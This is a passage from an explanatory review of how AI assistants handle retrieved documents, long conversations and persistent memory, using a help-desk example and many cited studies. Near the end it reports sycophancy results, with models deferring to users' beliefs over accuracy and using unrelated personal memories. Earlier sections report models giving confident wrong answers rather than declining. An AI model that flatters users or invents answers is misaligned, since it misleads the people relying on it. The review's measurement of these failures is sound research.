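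The scoring also required a reply to match the expected answer exactly, so "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which was selected as the capital in 1908" counted as wrong. Models tend to write longer answers when they have a text to refer to, so some of the "overturned" answers may just have been wordier. More lenient scoring raised the 15% to about 21%, which is still low. The numbers of right answers were also small, with fewer than 100 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

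Four of these studies happened to use Llama 3.1 8B, which makes it possible to compare them directly:

| Study | Documents | Closed-book | With documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Ma and Du | Articles written from the exam questions | 42.3% | 98.6% |
| Ross and colleagues | Five Wikipedia pages, at least one with the answer | 51.7% | 80.0% |
| Fasolino | Three passages, and an order to use nothing else | 83.7% | 77.6% |
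| Pandey | Short passages from a small sample of Wikipedia | 24.0% | 17.5% |

The second and last rows draw on the same collection of Google questions. Their closed-book scores differ largely because of the scoring. Ross and colleagues had a language model accept differently worded answers, and they had also removed questions with faulty answer keys. In Pandey's search, the top five passages contained the words of the answer for only 28% of the questions in that collection. Llama gained 28 points when the retrieved text was certain to contain the answer and lost about seven when it usually didn't. Since the model can use retrieved text, a developer with a small model has good reason to improve the search before giving up on retrieval.

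### Wrong answers and refusals

The identity counts admitting to having no answer as being as bad as giving a wrong one, but at a help desk, an assistant that admits it has no answer does less harm than one that invents a procedure. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates the two. It calls a context sufficient if someone could construct a plausible answer to the question from the information in it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. The definition does not require the answer to be true, so software can apply it without an answer key. A language model correctly classified 93% of 115 human-labelled examples.

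"Sufficient Context" tested only models from 2024 or earlier, but its findings are relevant to any system with imperfect retrieval. Adding documents made the models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 19%. Overall accuracy improved, but the models gave wrong answers more often than they declined, whether or not the documents contained enough information to answer the question. Better retrieval would therefore reduce the errors but not eliminate them.

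Blocking every answer for which the context is insufficient would discard many correct answers, because the models were right in 35–62% of those cases. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and in others the model filled a gap from its training. Joren and colleagues had more success when they combined the sufficiency check with the model's own estimate of its confidence and blocked only the answers that looked risky when both were considered. The share of correct answers among those that remained rose by 2–10%.

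Fasolino's model, by contrast, declined to answer whenever the documents didn't help. The difference is probably due to the prompt as much as the model. A strict rule to use only the documents suits a help desk that would rather pass a question to a human than risk a wrong instruction. If most questions are about common software that the model knows well, the same rule stops it from giving good answers.

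### Long context windows instead of retrieval

The largest context windows now hold about a million tokens, or some 2,500 pages, so some developers question whether they need to search for passages at all. They could instead insert every document and let the model find the relevant passages. This avoids the failures of chunking and search and keeps each passage next to its heading and the text around it.

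Banerjee and colleagues provide the most detailed recent comparison, though it used only 50 questions. With ten retrieved chunks, GPT-5 answered 60% of the multi-article news questions correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 48% and Gemini 3 Flash 44%. With full articles, the scores were 86%, 82% and 78%. But the full-text condition always included every article with a needed fact, plus 20 others, while the retrieval system had to search all 609 articles in the collection. The gap of 26 to 34 points therefore includes errors caused by failing to find the right articles.

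The test with research papers is fairer because full text and retrieval both used the same 11 papers. Full text scored higher for all five of the leading models, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about two to five of the 38 answerable questions. Three open models, tested on 200 questions, showed gaps of 0.07 to 0.24, which makes it less likely that the result was luck. Part of the advantage came from fewer refusals. The full-text system declined to answer 13–18% of the answerable questions, compared with 24–40% for the retrieval system.

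*LongR* (2026) also reports better results from long input. Its model, trained to consult a long text for evidence while it reasons, beat several retrieval systems on a test with long documents. However, some of those systems ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the advantage may come as much from the reasoning as from the complete text.

Two papers are more cautious. *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025) recommends long input when the evidence is spread evenly over many documents, and retrieval when a few passages contain everything that matters and the search can find them. Banerjee and colleagues' results fit this. Their retrieval system did worst on questions that needed several facts. In a text of a million characters, it had to return 920 chunks, about a fifth of the text, to be sure of including both relevant lines. *RAGSmith* (2025), which proposes a way to find the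 best combination of retrieval methods, notes from earlier comparisons that retrieval costs much less than giving the model the full text, and is nearly as accurate if the software uses the full text only for difficult questions.

Models with long windows still need retrieval to choose which documents to include, because many collections are too large to fit. The 609 news articles in Banerjee and colleagues' collection come to 1.2 million tokens, more than the largest windows described earlier can hold, and many companies have far more text than that. Even when a collection fits, including all of it makes every question slower and more expensive to answer, and models can lose accuracy as their input grows.

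Long context windows make larger pieces of text worth retrieving. The full-text condition in the news test averaged roughly 63,000 tokens, which many current models can easily accept. In effect, it showed how well a system could do if it found the right articles and inserted them whole. Ross and colleagues built a similar system, which searched for individual paragraphs but gave the model the full pages they came from, shortening only the longest. The help desk could likewise use its 500-token chunks to find the right chapter of a manual, then send the model the whole chapter.

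## What a long conversation does to accuracy

In the help-desk request, the conversation history takes up 8,000 of the 12,550 tokens. The assistant needs it because when the employee writes "I tried that and it still won't connect", only the earlier turns show what she tried. They also contain her corrections, such as that she is at home rather than in the office, and her preferences, such as getting one step at a time. But the same turns make the input longer, add material that no longer matters, and preserve any wrong guess the assistant has made.

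### Length and distraction

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that all of them became less accurate as the input grew. Many long-input tests get harder as they get longer, so a lower score could come from either change. Chroma kept the question and the sentence that answers it the same, and varied only the amount of unrelated text around them. Accuracy fell faster when the answer was less similar in meaning to the question. Chroma sells a retrieval database, so it stands to gain if developers send models less text, but its tests have good controls and it published the code.

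Chroma then added distractors, which are sentences that almost answer the question. For a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate, one distractor gave a professor's advice and another gave advice that the writer no longer believed. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew with input length. The Claude models often responded that they could find no answer, while the GPT models were more likely to give a confident wrong one. Support conversations accumulate similar distractors, because fixes that failed resemble the one that will work.

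Nelson Liu and colleagues had earlier found that models use facts in the middle of a long input less reliably than facts near either end, an effect they named "lost in the middle". Chroma put the answer in 11 positions and saw no notable difference. Position did matter when models had to copy a long run of one repeated word that contained a single different word. They placed the different word most accurately when it came near the beginning. The effect therefore seems to depend on the task, so a developer can't assume it has gone away.

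The Chroma test closest to a help desk used 306 questions about past chats. The models received either the whole chat history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. Claude Sonnet 4 could not work out how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, and it wrongly replied that the history gave no dates. But people had helped to pick out the relevant parts, and no search program selects that well, so a real system would probably gain less from trimming the history than these models did.

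Those models are more than a year old, and the best current ones have closed most of the gap on simple searches. OpenAI uses a test in which a long conversation contains eight similar requests and the model has to find the reply to one of them. On inputs of 512,000 to about a million tokens, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8%. On inputs half as long, the scores were 100% and 91.5%.

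Models vary widely in how much their scores fall when longer inputs are included. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens, with tasks that included retrieval, question answering and code. Overall scores for the whole range were on average 24.3% lower than scores for lengths up to 128,000 tokens. The drop was 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 60.5% for a version of GLM-4.7. Some of the models have context windows shorter than a million tokens, so the testing software cut the middle out of texts that didn't fit. The average drop therefore includes losses from text that those models never received.

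Length also affects some abilities far more than others. GPT-5.2's retrieval score fell from 88 to 47 when Huang and colleagues included the longest inputs, but it still scored 98 at learning a task from examples. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that leading models did well on several basic tasks with at least 128,000 tokens of input, but that their scores collapsed as the tasks became harder. The paper tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, all older than Astra. A near-perfect search score is weak evidence that a model can reason over everything in its context window. The help desk's history is only 20 pages long, so its content probably matters more than its length.

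### Sticking to an early guess

People often explain a problem piece by piece. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured what this does to accuracy. They took 600 complete instructions, for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school arithmetic problems, and split each one into short pieces. They then presented the same information in three ways:

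- FULL: the original instruction, in one message.
- CONCAT: all the pieces as a list, in one message.
- SHARDED: one piece per message, with a reply from the model after each.

In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. When the problem is split across several messages, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready, then gives his speed and target, and mentions the melting last. If the model answers before the last message, it will probably say three hours, but the correct answer is five.

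Across 15 models, CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. SHARDED scores were 39% lower than FULL scores, even though the model had several chances to answer in a SHARDED conversation, which ended as soon as it answered correctly. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two messages were enough to cause a drop.

The models had not simply become less capable. Laban and colleagues ran every task ten times and defined

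unreliability = 90th-percentile score − 10th-percentile score

The 90th-percentile score, which represents a model's good runs, fell by 16% from FULL to SHARDED, while unreliability rose by 112%. The same model with the same facts might solve a problem in one conversation and fail in the next. Removing most of the randomness from the models' output did little to reduce this inconsistency. At the lowest randomness setting, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 points with the full instruction but still about 30 with the split one.

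Laban and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to models answering too early. A model fills in missing details with assumptions, proposes a complete solution, and then revises it instead of starting again when a new fact contradicts it. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Scores did not fall on a translation task in which each message added two sentences, because a new sentence doesn't change the translation of the previous ones.

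The clearest evidence that earlier turns lower accuracy comes from a condition named RECAP, which ends a split conversation with a message restating every piece. GPT-4o scored 59.1% on four of the tasks without the restatement, 76.6% with it, and 90.9% when it received the same list with no conversation before it. The model had all the facts in the last two cases, so the earlier turns themselves probably explain most of the 14-point difference between them. This supports Laban and colleagues' advice that users ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it and take the result to a new conversation.

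Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with five models. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 13.7 points lower on SHARDED than on FULL, Grok 4.5 scored 16.4 lower and GPT-4o scored 19.3 lower. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original study, so comparing the newer models' losses with that figure would exaggerate the progress. Within the newer study, Luna's loss is about 30% smaller than GPT-4o's.

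Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies lower its accuracy. They replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged, but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 50.9% of the failures into successes and 14.7% of the successes into failures. There were more than twice as many successes as failures to begin with, so the net gain was only about six percentage points. Accuracy rose 22 points on tasks that involved calling software tools but fell 13 points on coding tasks, probably because an earlier draft of a program is useful to build on.

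Some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway. To check for this, Li and colleagues reran 40 selected conversations with Qwen3 14B, both with and without the model's earlier replies. Removing the replies raised the score by 36 points more than rerunning the conversations unchanged, so chance can't explain the effect in that model.

Accuracy also declines in real conversations, although the cause is less certain. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses medical questions asked by real patients. GPT-5's answers scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on later ones, and Claude Haiku had lost 25 points by the third question. These scores may have fallen because follow-up questions are harder to answer. The tests with split instructions avoid this problem because the task stays the same, but their simulated user keeps supplying facts even after a wrong answer, when a real employee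 might object.

### When each message triggers a search

Retrieval adds a further problem, because the employee's messages also determine which documents the software finds. Handa and Azad (2026) tested this in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* with 750 questions that each require several facts. They simulated 1.5 million conversations, combining ten models with seven retrieval methods and adding a closed-book condition.

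One test question asks when a *Real Housewives* series began, and identifies the series as the one from the largest city in the state where the radio station WEKL transmits. WEKL is in Augusta, Georgia, a state whose largest city is Atlanta, and the Atlanta series began on October 7, 2008. In the FULL condition, the software searches once with the complete question. In CONCAT, it searches once with a list of four clues: the user wants a start date, the series is *Real Housewives*, it comes from a state's largest city, and WEKL transmits in that state. In SHARDED, the clues arrive in four messages, and the software searches before each reply.

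Handa and Azad print a SHARDED conversation in which the software used only the latest message as its search query. After the second clue, Llama 3.3 70B found the dates of both the New York and the Atlanta series and chose New York's. The third message mentioned only "the largest city of the state", and the search returned unrelated pages, including one about a temple in Taiwan. The fourth message named WEKL, and the model gave the right date. The conversation counts as a success because it is scored on its best answer, but a real user might have left with the wrong date two messages earlier.

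The three conditions make it possible to separate two kinds of loss:

FULL − SHARDED = (FULL − CONCAT) + (CONCAT − SHARDED)

The first bracket shows the loss from rephrasing the question as a list of clues, and the second shows the loss from spreading those clues over several turns. The table gives the results when the software searched using all the user's messages so far. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the expected answer.

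| Retrieval method | How it searches | FULL score | Effect of rephrasing | Effect of several turns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG2 | Matches the query to stored facts and follows links between them | 50.6 | −7.1 | +0.3 | −6.8 |
| RAPTOR | Compares embeddings of passages and summaries | 46.4 | −8.1 | +2.2 | −5.8 |
| HippoRAG | Extracts names from the query and follows links | 45.6 | −1.4 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
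| Dense | Compares embeddings of passages | 45.4 | −7.2 | +1.2 | −6.0 |
| ToG-2 | Extracts names, then a model chooses which links to follow | 44.4 | −2.8 | −0.9 | −3.7 |
| BM25 | Matches exact words | 36.5 | −11.7 | +5.2 | −6.5 |
| LightRAG | Extracts keywords and follows links | 36.3 | −2.0 | −0.2 | −2.1 |
| None (closed-book) | | 23.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 | −4.0 |

The average loss across the seven methods was 5.1 points, or 11.7% of the FULL score. It rose to 7.1 points, or 16.3%, when the software searched only with the latest message. Only BM25 did better with the latest message alone.

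Four of the methods found less evidence when the question was rephrased as a list of clues, but spreading the clues over several turns partly made up for this because the software searched more times. BM25's top five passages included 46% of the needed evidence for the original question and 19% for the list of clues. Its searches across a SHARDED conversation found 35% in total.

HippoRAG2 had the highest score on single questions, and it lost the most points in conversation under both ways of searching. With all the user's messages in the query, though, its score fell by a smaller proportion than BM25's (13% compared with 18%), and it still had the highest score in SHARDED conversations. A developer could reasonably choose it, but shouldn't expect it to do as well in conversation as it does on single questions.

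Better searching would not remove the whole loss. Handa and Azad selected pairs of conversations where the software had found every needed passage in both the FULL and the SHARDED version. The models still scored 73.7 on the FULL versions and 62.1 on the SHARDED ones, so they often failed to combine evidence that had arrived at different times. The difference ranged from 4 points for Gemma 4 31B to 19 for Qwen3 14B. Unreliability rose by 47% overall, from 13.4 to 19.7 points, while scores in the best runs fell by only 1.9 points.

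Repeating the earlier clues helps if the retrieval method can handle the repetition. Handa and Azad tested RECAP with three models, using only the final restatement as the search query. It recovered 92–123% of the lost accuracy for HippoRAG, LightRAG and ToG-2, but only 7–39% for the other four methods. Repeating all the clues in every message is more realistic, because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. This gave similar results for the first three methods, recovered 38–49% of the loss for Dense, RAPTOR and HippoRAG2, and made BM25 worse.

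This is probably because HippoRAG, LightRAG and ToG-2 use a language model to extract names or keywords before searching, so exact wording affects them less. The help desk compares plain embeddings, as the Dense method does, and that method lost 7.2 points from rephrasing alone. So the help desk's developers might gain more by having a model rewrite the conversation as one compact question before each search than by pasting the employee's messages together. Handa and Azad did not test such a rewriter.

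### Cutting and compressing the history

A long enough conversation exceeds the context window, and many applications shorten it well before then to save money. The simplest method is truncation, which deletes part of the history, usually the oldest turns. If the help desk kept only the latest 2,000 of the conversation's 8,000 tokens, it might lose the employee's description of the original problem. Cutting the middle instead would keep that description but might delete her later correction that she is working from home.

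A turn's age is also a poor predictor of whether it does harm. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone wrong and removed one of the model's replies at a time. Removing a reply improved the result in 32% of cases, made it worse in 11% and changed nothing in the rest. The reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on the effect. A rule that deletes the oldest turns would therefore remove useful replies along with harmful ones.

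Many applications summarise older turns instead of deleting them. *Application-Layer Dual Memory for Conversational AI* (Jena, Padmanabhan and Arumugam, 2026) describes the usual process, compaction, in which the software replaces older turns with a summary when the window is nearly full. The summary preserves the general thread of the conversation but not every fact or decision. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can omit details such as why a fix failed, but doesn't say how often this happens. At the help desk, such an omission could lead the assistant to recommend the failed fix again.

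The losses add up because each new summary draws on the previous one. Suppose that a summary keeps any given detail with probability p, independently each time. After k compactions, the chance that the detail is still there is

P(detail survives) = pᵏ

If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, a detail from the start of the conversation has a 59% chance of surviving five summaries. The 90% is only illustrative, and a good summary would keep the employee's main problem far more reliably than an error code she mentioned once.

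A model can still score very well when software compacts its history. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar environments behave. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with software that compacts long histories and preserves the model's reasoning between requests. With the test's standard software it scored 62.7%, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog in September 2026. Because compaction and preserved reasoning were introduced together, the improvement may have come entirely from the preserved reasoning.

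A safer design keeps the original turns outside the context window and lets the software search them. Jena and colleagues at the IT company Infosys built a system that adds up to five excerpts from old turns to each request. It adds fewer as the window fills and none once the window is 80% full, so that the excerpts don't force another compaction. OpenAI has introduced a similar option in its coding tool, Codex, where Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a session for anything missing from the notes. Like a document search, this kind of search can miss things. If the employee asks "what was that code again?", the software has to find the right turn from a question that hardly describes it.

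## How persistent memory works and how well it recalls

When the help-desk employee's laptop loses its network connection again next week, the assistant can build on this week's repair only if a program has saved information about it.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe persistent memory as a cycle of writing, retrieving and generating. Writing adds records to a store:

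M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

Here M is the store before the session, and U is the user's input, including any documents she attaches. W produces new records from the two, and the union sign ∪ adds them to the old ones. In a later session the user sends a new input, U′, and the system produces an answer, y:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

R retrieves the memories that seem relevant, and G, the language model, generates an answer from them and the new input. If the employee mentions her Mac this week, W may save "uses a Mac". When she reports the fault again, R has to retrieve that memory and G has to use it. If any of these steps fails, she may get instructions for Windows.

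The first equation only adds records, so if the employee swaps her Mac for a Windows laptop, the store keeps the outdated record alongside the new one. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026) therefore also includes deletion and consolidation, which merges duplicates and resolves contradictions.

### Who saves and who searches

In some assistants, the answering model saves memories by calling a tool during the conversation. In others, a separate memory manager reads the exchange and selects what to keep, as with Mem0, a widely used memory system. A model with a tool can save something as soon as the employee says "remember this", but it has to identify what is worth saving while helping with her laptop. A memory manager examines every exchange, but the answering model has no control over what the manager keeps.

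Retrieval can also be left to the model, which searches the store when it decides to, or to software that inserts memories before every turn. Jena and colleagues combine the two. Their software automatically inserts excerpts from old turns and all the facts saved in the current session. The model has to request facts from earlier sessions, which stops the inserted text from growing without limit.

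The large consumer assistants seem to use a simpler method. According to *PersistBench*, system prompts that users extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest that all three usually put a fixed set of memories into the context window when a conversation starts. The paper describes ChatGPT as extracting memories at each turn and Claude as extracting them at the end of a session. A few months later, Pulipaka and colleagues listed all three among the assistants whose model controls what it saves.

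### Five kinds of store

Memory systems also differ in what they store. The table is based on descriptions by Goel and colleagues and by Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*.

| Design | Example | What it stores | When a fact changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts | Mem0 | Short separate statements | A language model updates or removes the old statement |
| Linked notes | A-MEM | Notes with descriptive labels and links to related notes | A new note can trigger changes to older ones |
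| Relation graph | Zep (Graphiti) | People and things, the relations between them, and when each relation held | The graph records when the old fact stopped being true |
| Tiered memory | Letta, the successor to MemGPT | A small core that is always in context, and a searchable archive | An internal agent edits the core |
| Everything in context | The consumer assistants described above | A list of memories, or whole conversations | The old and new versions may both reach the model |

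When the employee switches from a Mac to a Windows laptop in June, Mem0 should replace "uses a Mac" with "uses Windows", while Zep should record that she used a Mac until June. The difference matters if she later asks about a file she saved in May. Putting every memory in context avoids failed searches, but every conversation then includes all of them, even those unrelated to the question.

### Three tests of recall

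Researchers usually measure memory by giving a system old conversations and then asking questions about them. LongMemEval has 500 questions, each with its own conversation history of about 100,000 tokens. Some questions require the system to recall a single fact. Others require it to combine several sessions, work out dates, use the latest version of a fact or say that the history doesn't contain the answer.

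LoCoMo has ten conversations, averaging about 16,000 tokens each, but 1,986 questions. *MemMachine* (2026) lists 841 that need one fact, 282 that need several, 321 about time and 96 that need wider knowledge. The remaining 446 are deliberately misleading, and many researchers leave them out. PersonaMem v2 tests whether a system stays consistent about a user's habits, preferences and personal history, with 589 questions on 222 conversations.

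### Extracted facts against the full history

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit compared a system built on Mem0 with giving the model every old conversation in full. They used GPT-5-mini to answer the questions in both cases, and also tried the full history with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model.

| Test | Mem0 with GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-5-mini | Full history, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | 49.0% | 82.4% | 48.2% |
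| LoCoMo | 57.7% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| PersonaMem v2 | 62.5% | 69.8% | 60.5% |

They attribute the gap to compression. On LongMemEval, extraction reduced the average history from about 101,600 tokens to 2,909, a ratio of roughly 35 to 1. For a question about how many days had passed between visits to two New York museums, the system had kept only an interest in "art-themed day trips" and answered zero, while the model with the full history correctly answered seven. Another user had worked as a marketing specialist at a startup, but the retrieved note included only that the user had managed interns there. A third had gone from two yoga classes a week to three, but the system still answered two.

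This process preserves habits and preferences better because they tend to be stable and fit into a short sentence. That probably explains the smaller gap on PersonaMem v2.

Some of the loss may come from the search rather than the compression. The system extracted about 206 facts per history but passed only 20 of them to the answering model, so that model could miss a fact that had been extracted. The extraction was done by GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, and a stronger one might have kept the museum dates. The system's main advantage was cost, since it became cheaper than resending a 100,000-token history after about ten questions.

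### Systems that keep the original words

Later in 2026, several memory systems did better than giving the model the full history. *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces one, SoMem, in which a language model writes and reorganises documents on topics such as a user's work history. Each statement has a date and a link to the messages it came from. To answer a question, the model can run several searches, open a document and follow its links back to the user's own words.

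With GPT-6 Luna as the answering model, SoMem scored 89.0% on LoCoMo and 76.5% on LongMemEval. The same model scored 84.2% and 65.8% with the full history, and 80.3% and 72.8% with Mem0. When Fu and colleagues blocked access to the original messages, SoMem's LoCoMo score fell to 80.3%, the same as Mem0's. Blocking the topic documents lowered it only to 86.0%. Most of SoMem's advantage over Mem0 on LoCoMo therefore seems to come from keeping the original text, and less of it from organising that text.

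The comparison with the full history is uneven because SoMem could take up to 20 turns to search and read before answering, while the model with the full history had to answer directly, without tools or reasoning. The stored documents do work with other models. Fu and colleagues combined three models that wrote memories with four that answered questions, and LoCoMo accuracy stayed between 90.1% and 93.3%, so a company could probably change its answering model without rebuilding its store.

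Goel and colleagues, at the Canadian institute Mila and at Mozilla, tested several memory systems with the same answering model, GPT-5.6 Luna. No system scored highest on every test. On LoCoMo, which has short conversations, putting the conversation history in the model's context scored 93.8%, ahead of HippoRAG 2, which keeps the original passages (89.4%), and Mem0 (81.2%). On LongMemEval, putting the history in context scored 51.0%, while HippoRAG 2 and Mem0 scored about 71%. On BEAM, which has conversations of up to ten million tokens, HippoRAG 2 scored 59.7% at one million tokens, twice the score from putting the history in context. But the context had a fixed length limit and kept only the most recent text, so at one million tokens it held roughly an eighth of what the user had said.

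Remembering facts also did little to help the model learn from experience. When Goel and colleagues gave it a series of science, mathematics and programming tasks, with its earlier attempts in memory, no memory system scored more than 1.4 points above the model without memory.

### Why published scores disagree

Published scores for the same memory system on the same test can differ by more than 30 points. The next table adds results from *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which used DeepSeek V4 Flash.

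| Study | Answering model | Judge | LongMemEval: Mem0 / history | LoCoMo: Mem0 / history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, three votes | 49.0 / 82.4 | 57.7 / 92.9 |
| Fan and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.4 / 66.6 | 46.2 / 58.7 |
| Goel and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4o-mini | 71.0 / 51.0 | 81.2 / 93.8 |
| Fu and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-4o-mini | 72.8 / 65.8 | 80.3 / 84.2 |

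Scores on LoCoMo differ partly because studies use different questions. The two studies with the higher Mem0 scores left out the misleading questions, a practice that *Chain-of-Memory* (2026) traces to Mem0's own evaluation. A system that answered 80% of the other questions correctly and none of the misleading ones would score 62% on the full set, so the omission could account for up to 18 points.

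The answering model's settings may explain why the full history won so clearly in one study and lost in two others on LongMemEval. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit left GPT-5-mini on its default settings, which normally include reasoning, while the other three studies switched reasoning off. Given the full history without reasoning, GPT-6 Luna still found at least 90% of the facts a user or assistant had stated in a single session, but it got only 51% right when it had to combine sessions and 42% when it had to reason about time. Reasoning may not fully explain the difference, because Fan and colleagues switched it on for 50 LongMemEval questions and saw no improvement.

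Researchers may also set up a rival's system badly. Fu and colleagues measured 74.5% on LongMemEval for a system called LightMem, but Fan and colleagues measured 5.6%. Fan and colleagues' model also scored 5.6% with no memory, which suggests that LightMem's memories were not reaching the model in a usable form and that the low score reflects the set-up more than LightMem's design.

Fu, Goel and Fan each tested a system their own team had built, and so did *MemMachine*. *MemMachine* says that memory systems outperform the full history even on LoCoMo's short conversations, but in the table the full history beats Mem0 on LoCoMo in all four studies. Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons between studies, though developers would learn more from a test with their own company's conversations and model.

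### Using memory to finish a task

Besides answering questions about the past, a help-desk assistant may need to use last week's diagnosis to choose this week's repair. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this use of memory with 701 tasks, each split into sessions that depend on earlier ones. In a shopping task, for example, the model might buy a television in one session and choose a stand that fits it in a later one. Other tasks involve planning group trips, searching the web under a growing list of conditions, and working through proofs and derivations from research papers.

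GPT-5-mini's average success rate was 16% with the full history, 13% with Mem0, 14% with Letta and 20% with a plain embedding search over the original text. He et al. conclude that external memory does not reliably beat the full history, but their average gives the 20 physics problems as much weight as the 221 web searches. With Mem0, the model solved 25% of the physics problems, compared with 50% with the full history, a difference of five problems. It completed 24% of the web searches with Mem0 and 6% with the full history. Across all 701 tasks, counted equally, it completed about 65 with Mem0 and about 33 with the full history.

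Web search produced the longest records, at more than 120,000 tokens, which may be why selecting from them helped. Trip planning required exact details, such as which restaurant Rebecca had chosen for the second day, and every method's success rate rounded to zero. With partial credit, the model met 52% of the requirements using the full history, 50% using embedding search and 24% using Mem0. Mem0's low score fits the evidence that extraction discards details a later task may need.

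Memory also can't make up for a model that is too weak for the task. *Harness the Memory* (2026) repeated the trip-planning test with Qwen3 8B, a small model, which scored between 2.6% and 4.0% in partial credit with every kind of memory.

### Outdated facts

A memory that was correct when saved can later become wrong. Finding the newer fact doesn't always solve the problem, because the model also has to work out what else has changed. Suppose the employee says that her team of eight needs eight software licences, and later mentions that two colleagues have left. The store may now contain both statements, but neither gives the correct number of licences, which is six.

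Fan and colleagues built 234 conversations around changes of this kind. With the full conversation in context, DeepSeek V4 Flash answered only 14.9% of the questions correctly, and 64% of its answers were the specific mistake the researchers had predicted for a reader who fails to keep track of the changes. With Mem0, it answered 17.7% correctly. The researchers' own system, which marks replaced facts and flags anything that depends on them, reached 36.3%.

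These conversations were designed to catch simple strategies, so the failure rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The researchers' check on LongMemEval is a better one. They gave the same model all the evidence it needed for 306 questions, and it failed 36. Two AI judges attributed 16 of those failures, or about 5% of all the questions, to an outdated or incomplete version of the facts. Human reviewers tended to blame this cause less often.

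Fan and colleagues told models, when answering, to list each relevant value and its changes in order, then recalculate anything that depended on them. On 60 of the designed conversations, this raised accuracy by 32 to 67 points across six memory and retrieval systems. The gain was 15 to 32 points when compared with equally long notes without this structure.

Users can't count on an assistant to delete or change a stored fact when they ask. Goel and colleagues had simulated users ask for one fact to be deleted and another changed. The best system, their own MilaMem, carried out 47% of the deletions, and no system carried out more than 3.7% of the changes. The test was strict, because an answer failed if it mentioned both the old and the new version or left a dependent fact unchanged. Mem0 scored zero on deletions partly because the test software did not connect to its delete function. When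 users asked what the assistant remembered about a topic, the answers earned between 66% and 84% of the marks for completeness and accuracy. An employee who asks the assistant to forget her old laptop should therefore check the saved memories directly, if the application lets her.

### Memories in the wrong context

A correct, current memory can still do harm if the model uses it where it doesn't belong, such as by mentioning an employee's divorce in advice about her laptop. *PersistBench* tests this with 200 questions, each accompanied by memories from unrelated parts of the user's life. Another 200 test sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. These questions call for an objective answer, but the stored memories include the user's beliefs, claimed expertise or sense of identity. A final 100 test whether models use memories that are relevant.

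| Model | Used an unrelated memory | Deferred to the user's beliefs | Missed a useful memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Median of 18 models | 53% | 97.8% | 16.5% |

These are not estimates of how often the problem occurs in everyday use. The researchers used an automated search to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. In the first two columns, they also counted a question as failed if any of three attempts went wrong. If a single attempt fails with probability f, and the attempts are independent, then

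P(at least one failure in three) = 1 − (1 − f)³

For the median model to fail 53% of the questions, f would have to be about 22% if all the questions were equally hard, or 53% if the same questions failed every time. The equivalent range for deferring to the user's beliefs is 72–98%, which is still very high. The models are also about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

The memories themselves cause much of the problem. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between questions, the use of unrelated memories fell by a factor of two to twelve. Switching memory off substantially reduced sycophancy but did not eliminate it.

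The consequences can be worse when the assistant writes to someone other than the user. CIMemories, a test by Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), gives a model an invented user's personal details and a task such as applying for a bank loan or emailing a landlord. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) explains that labels show which details would be inappropriate to share, such as medical history in a loan application. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) identifies only two tests aimed directly at the use of memories from one part of a user's life in another, CIMemories and *PersistBench*.

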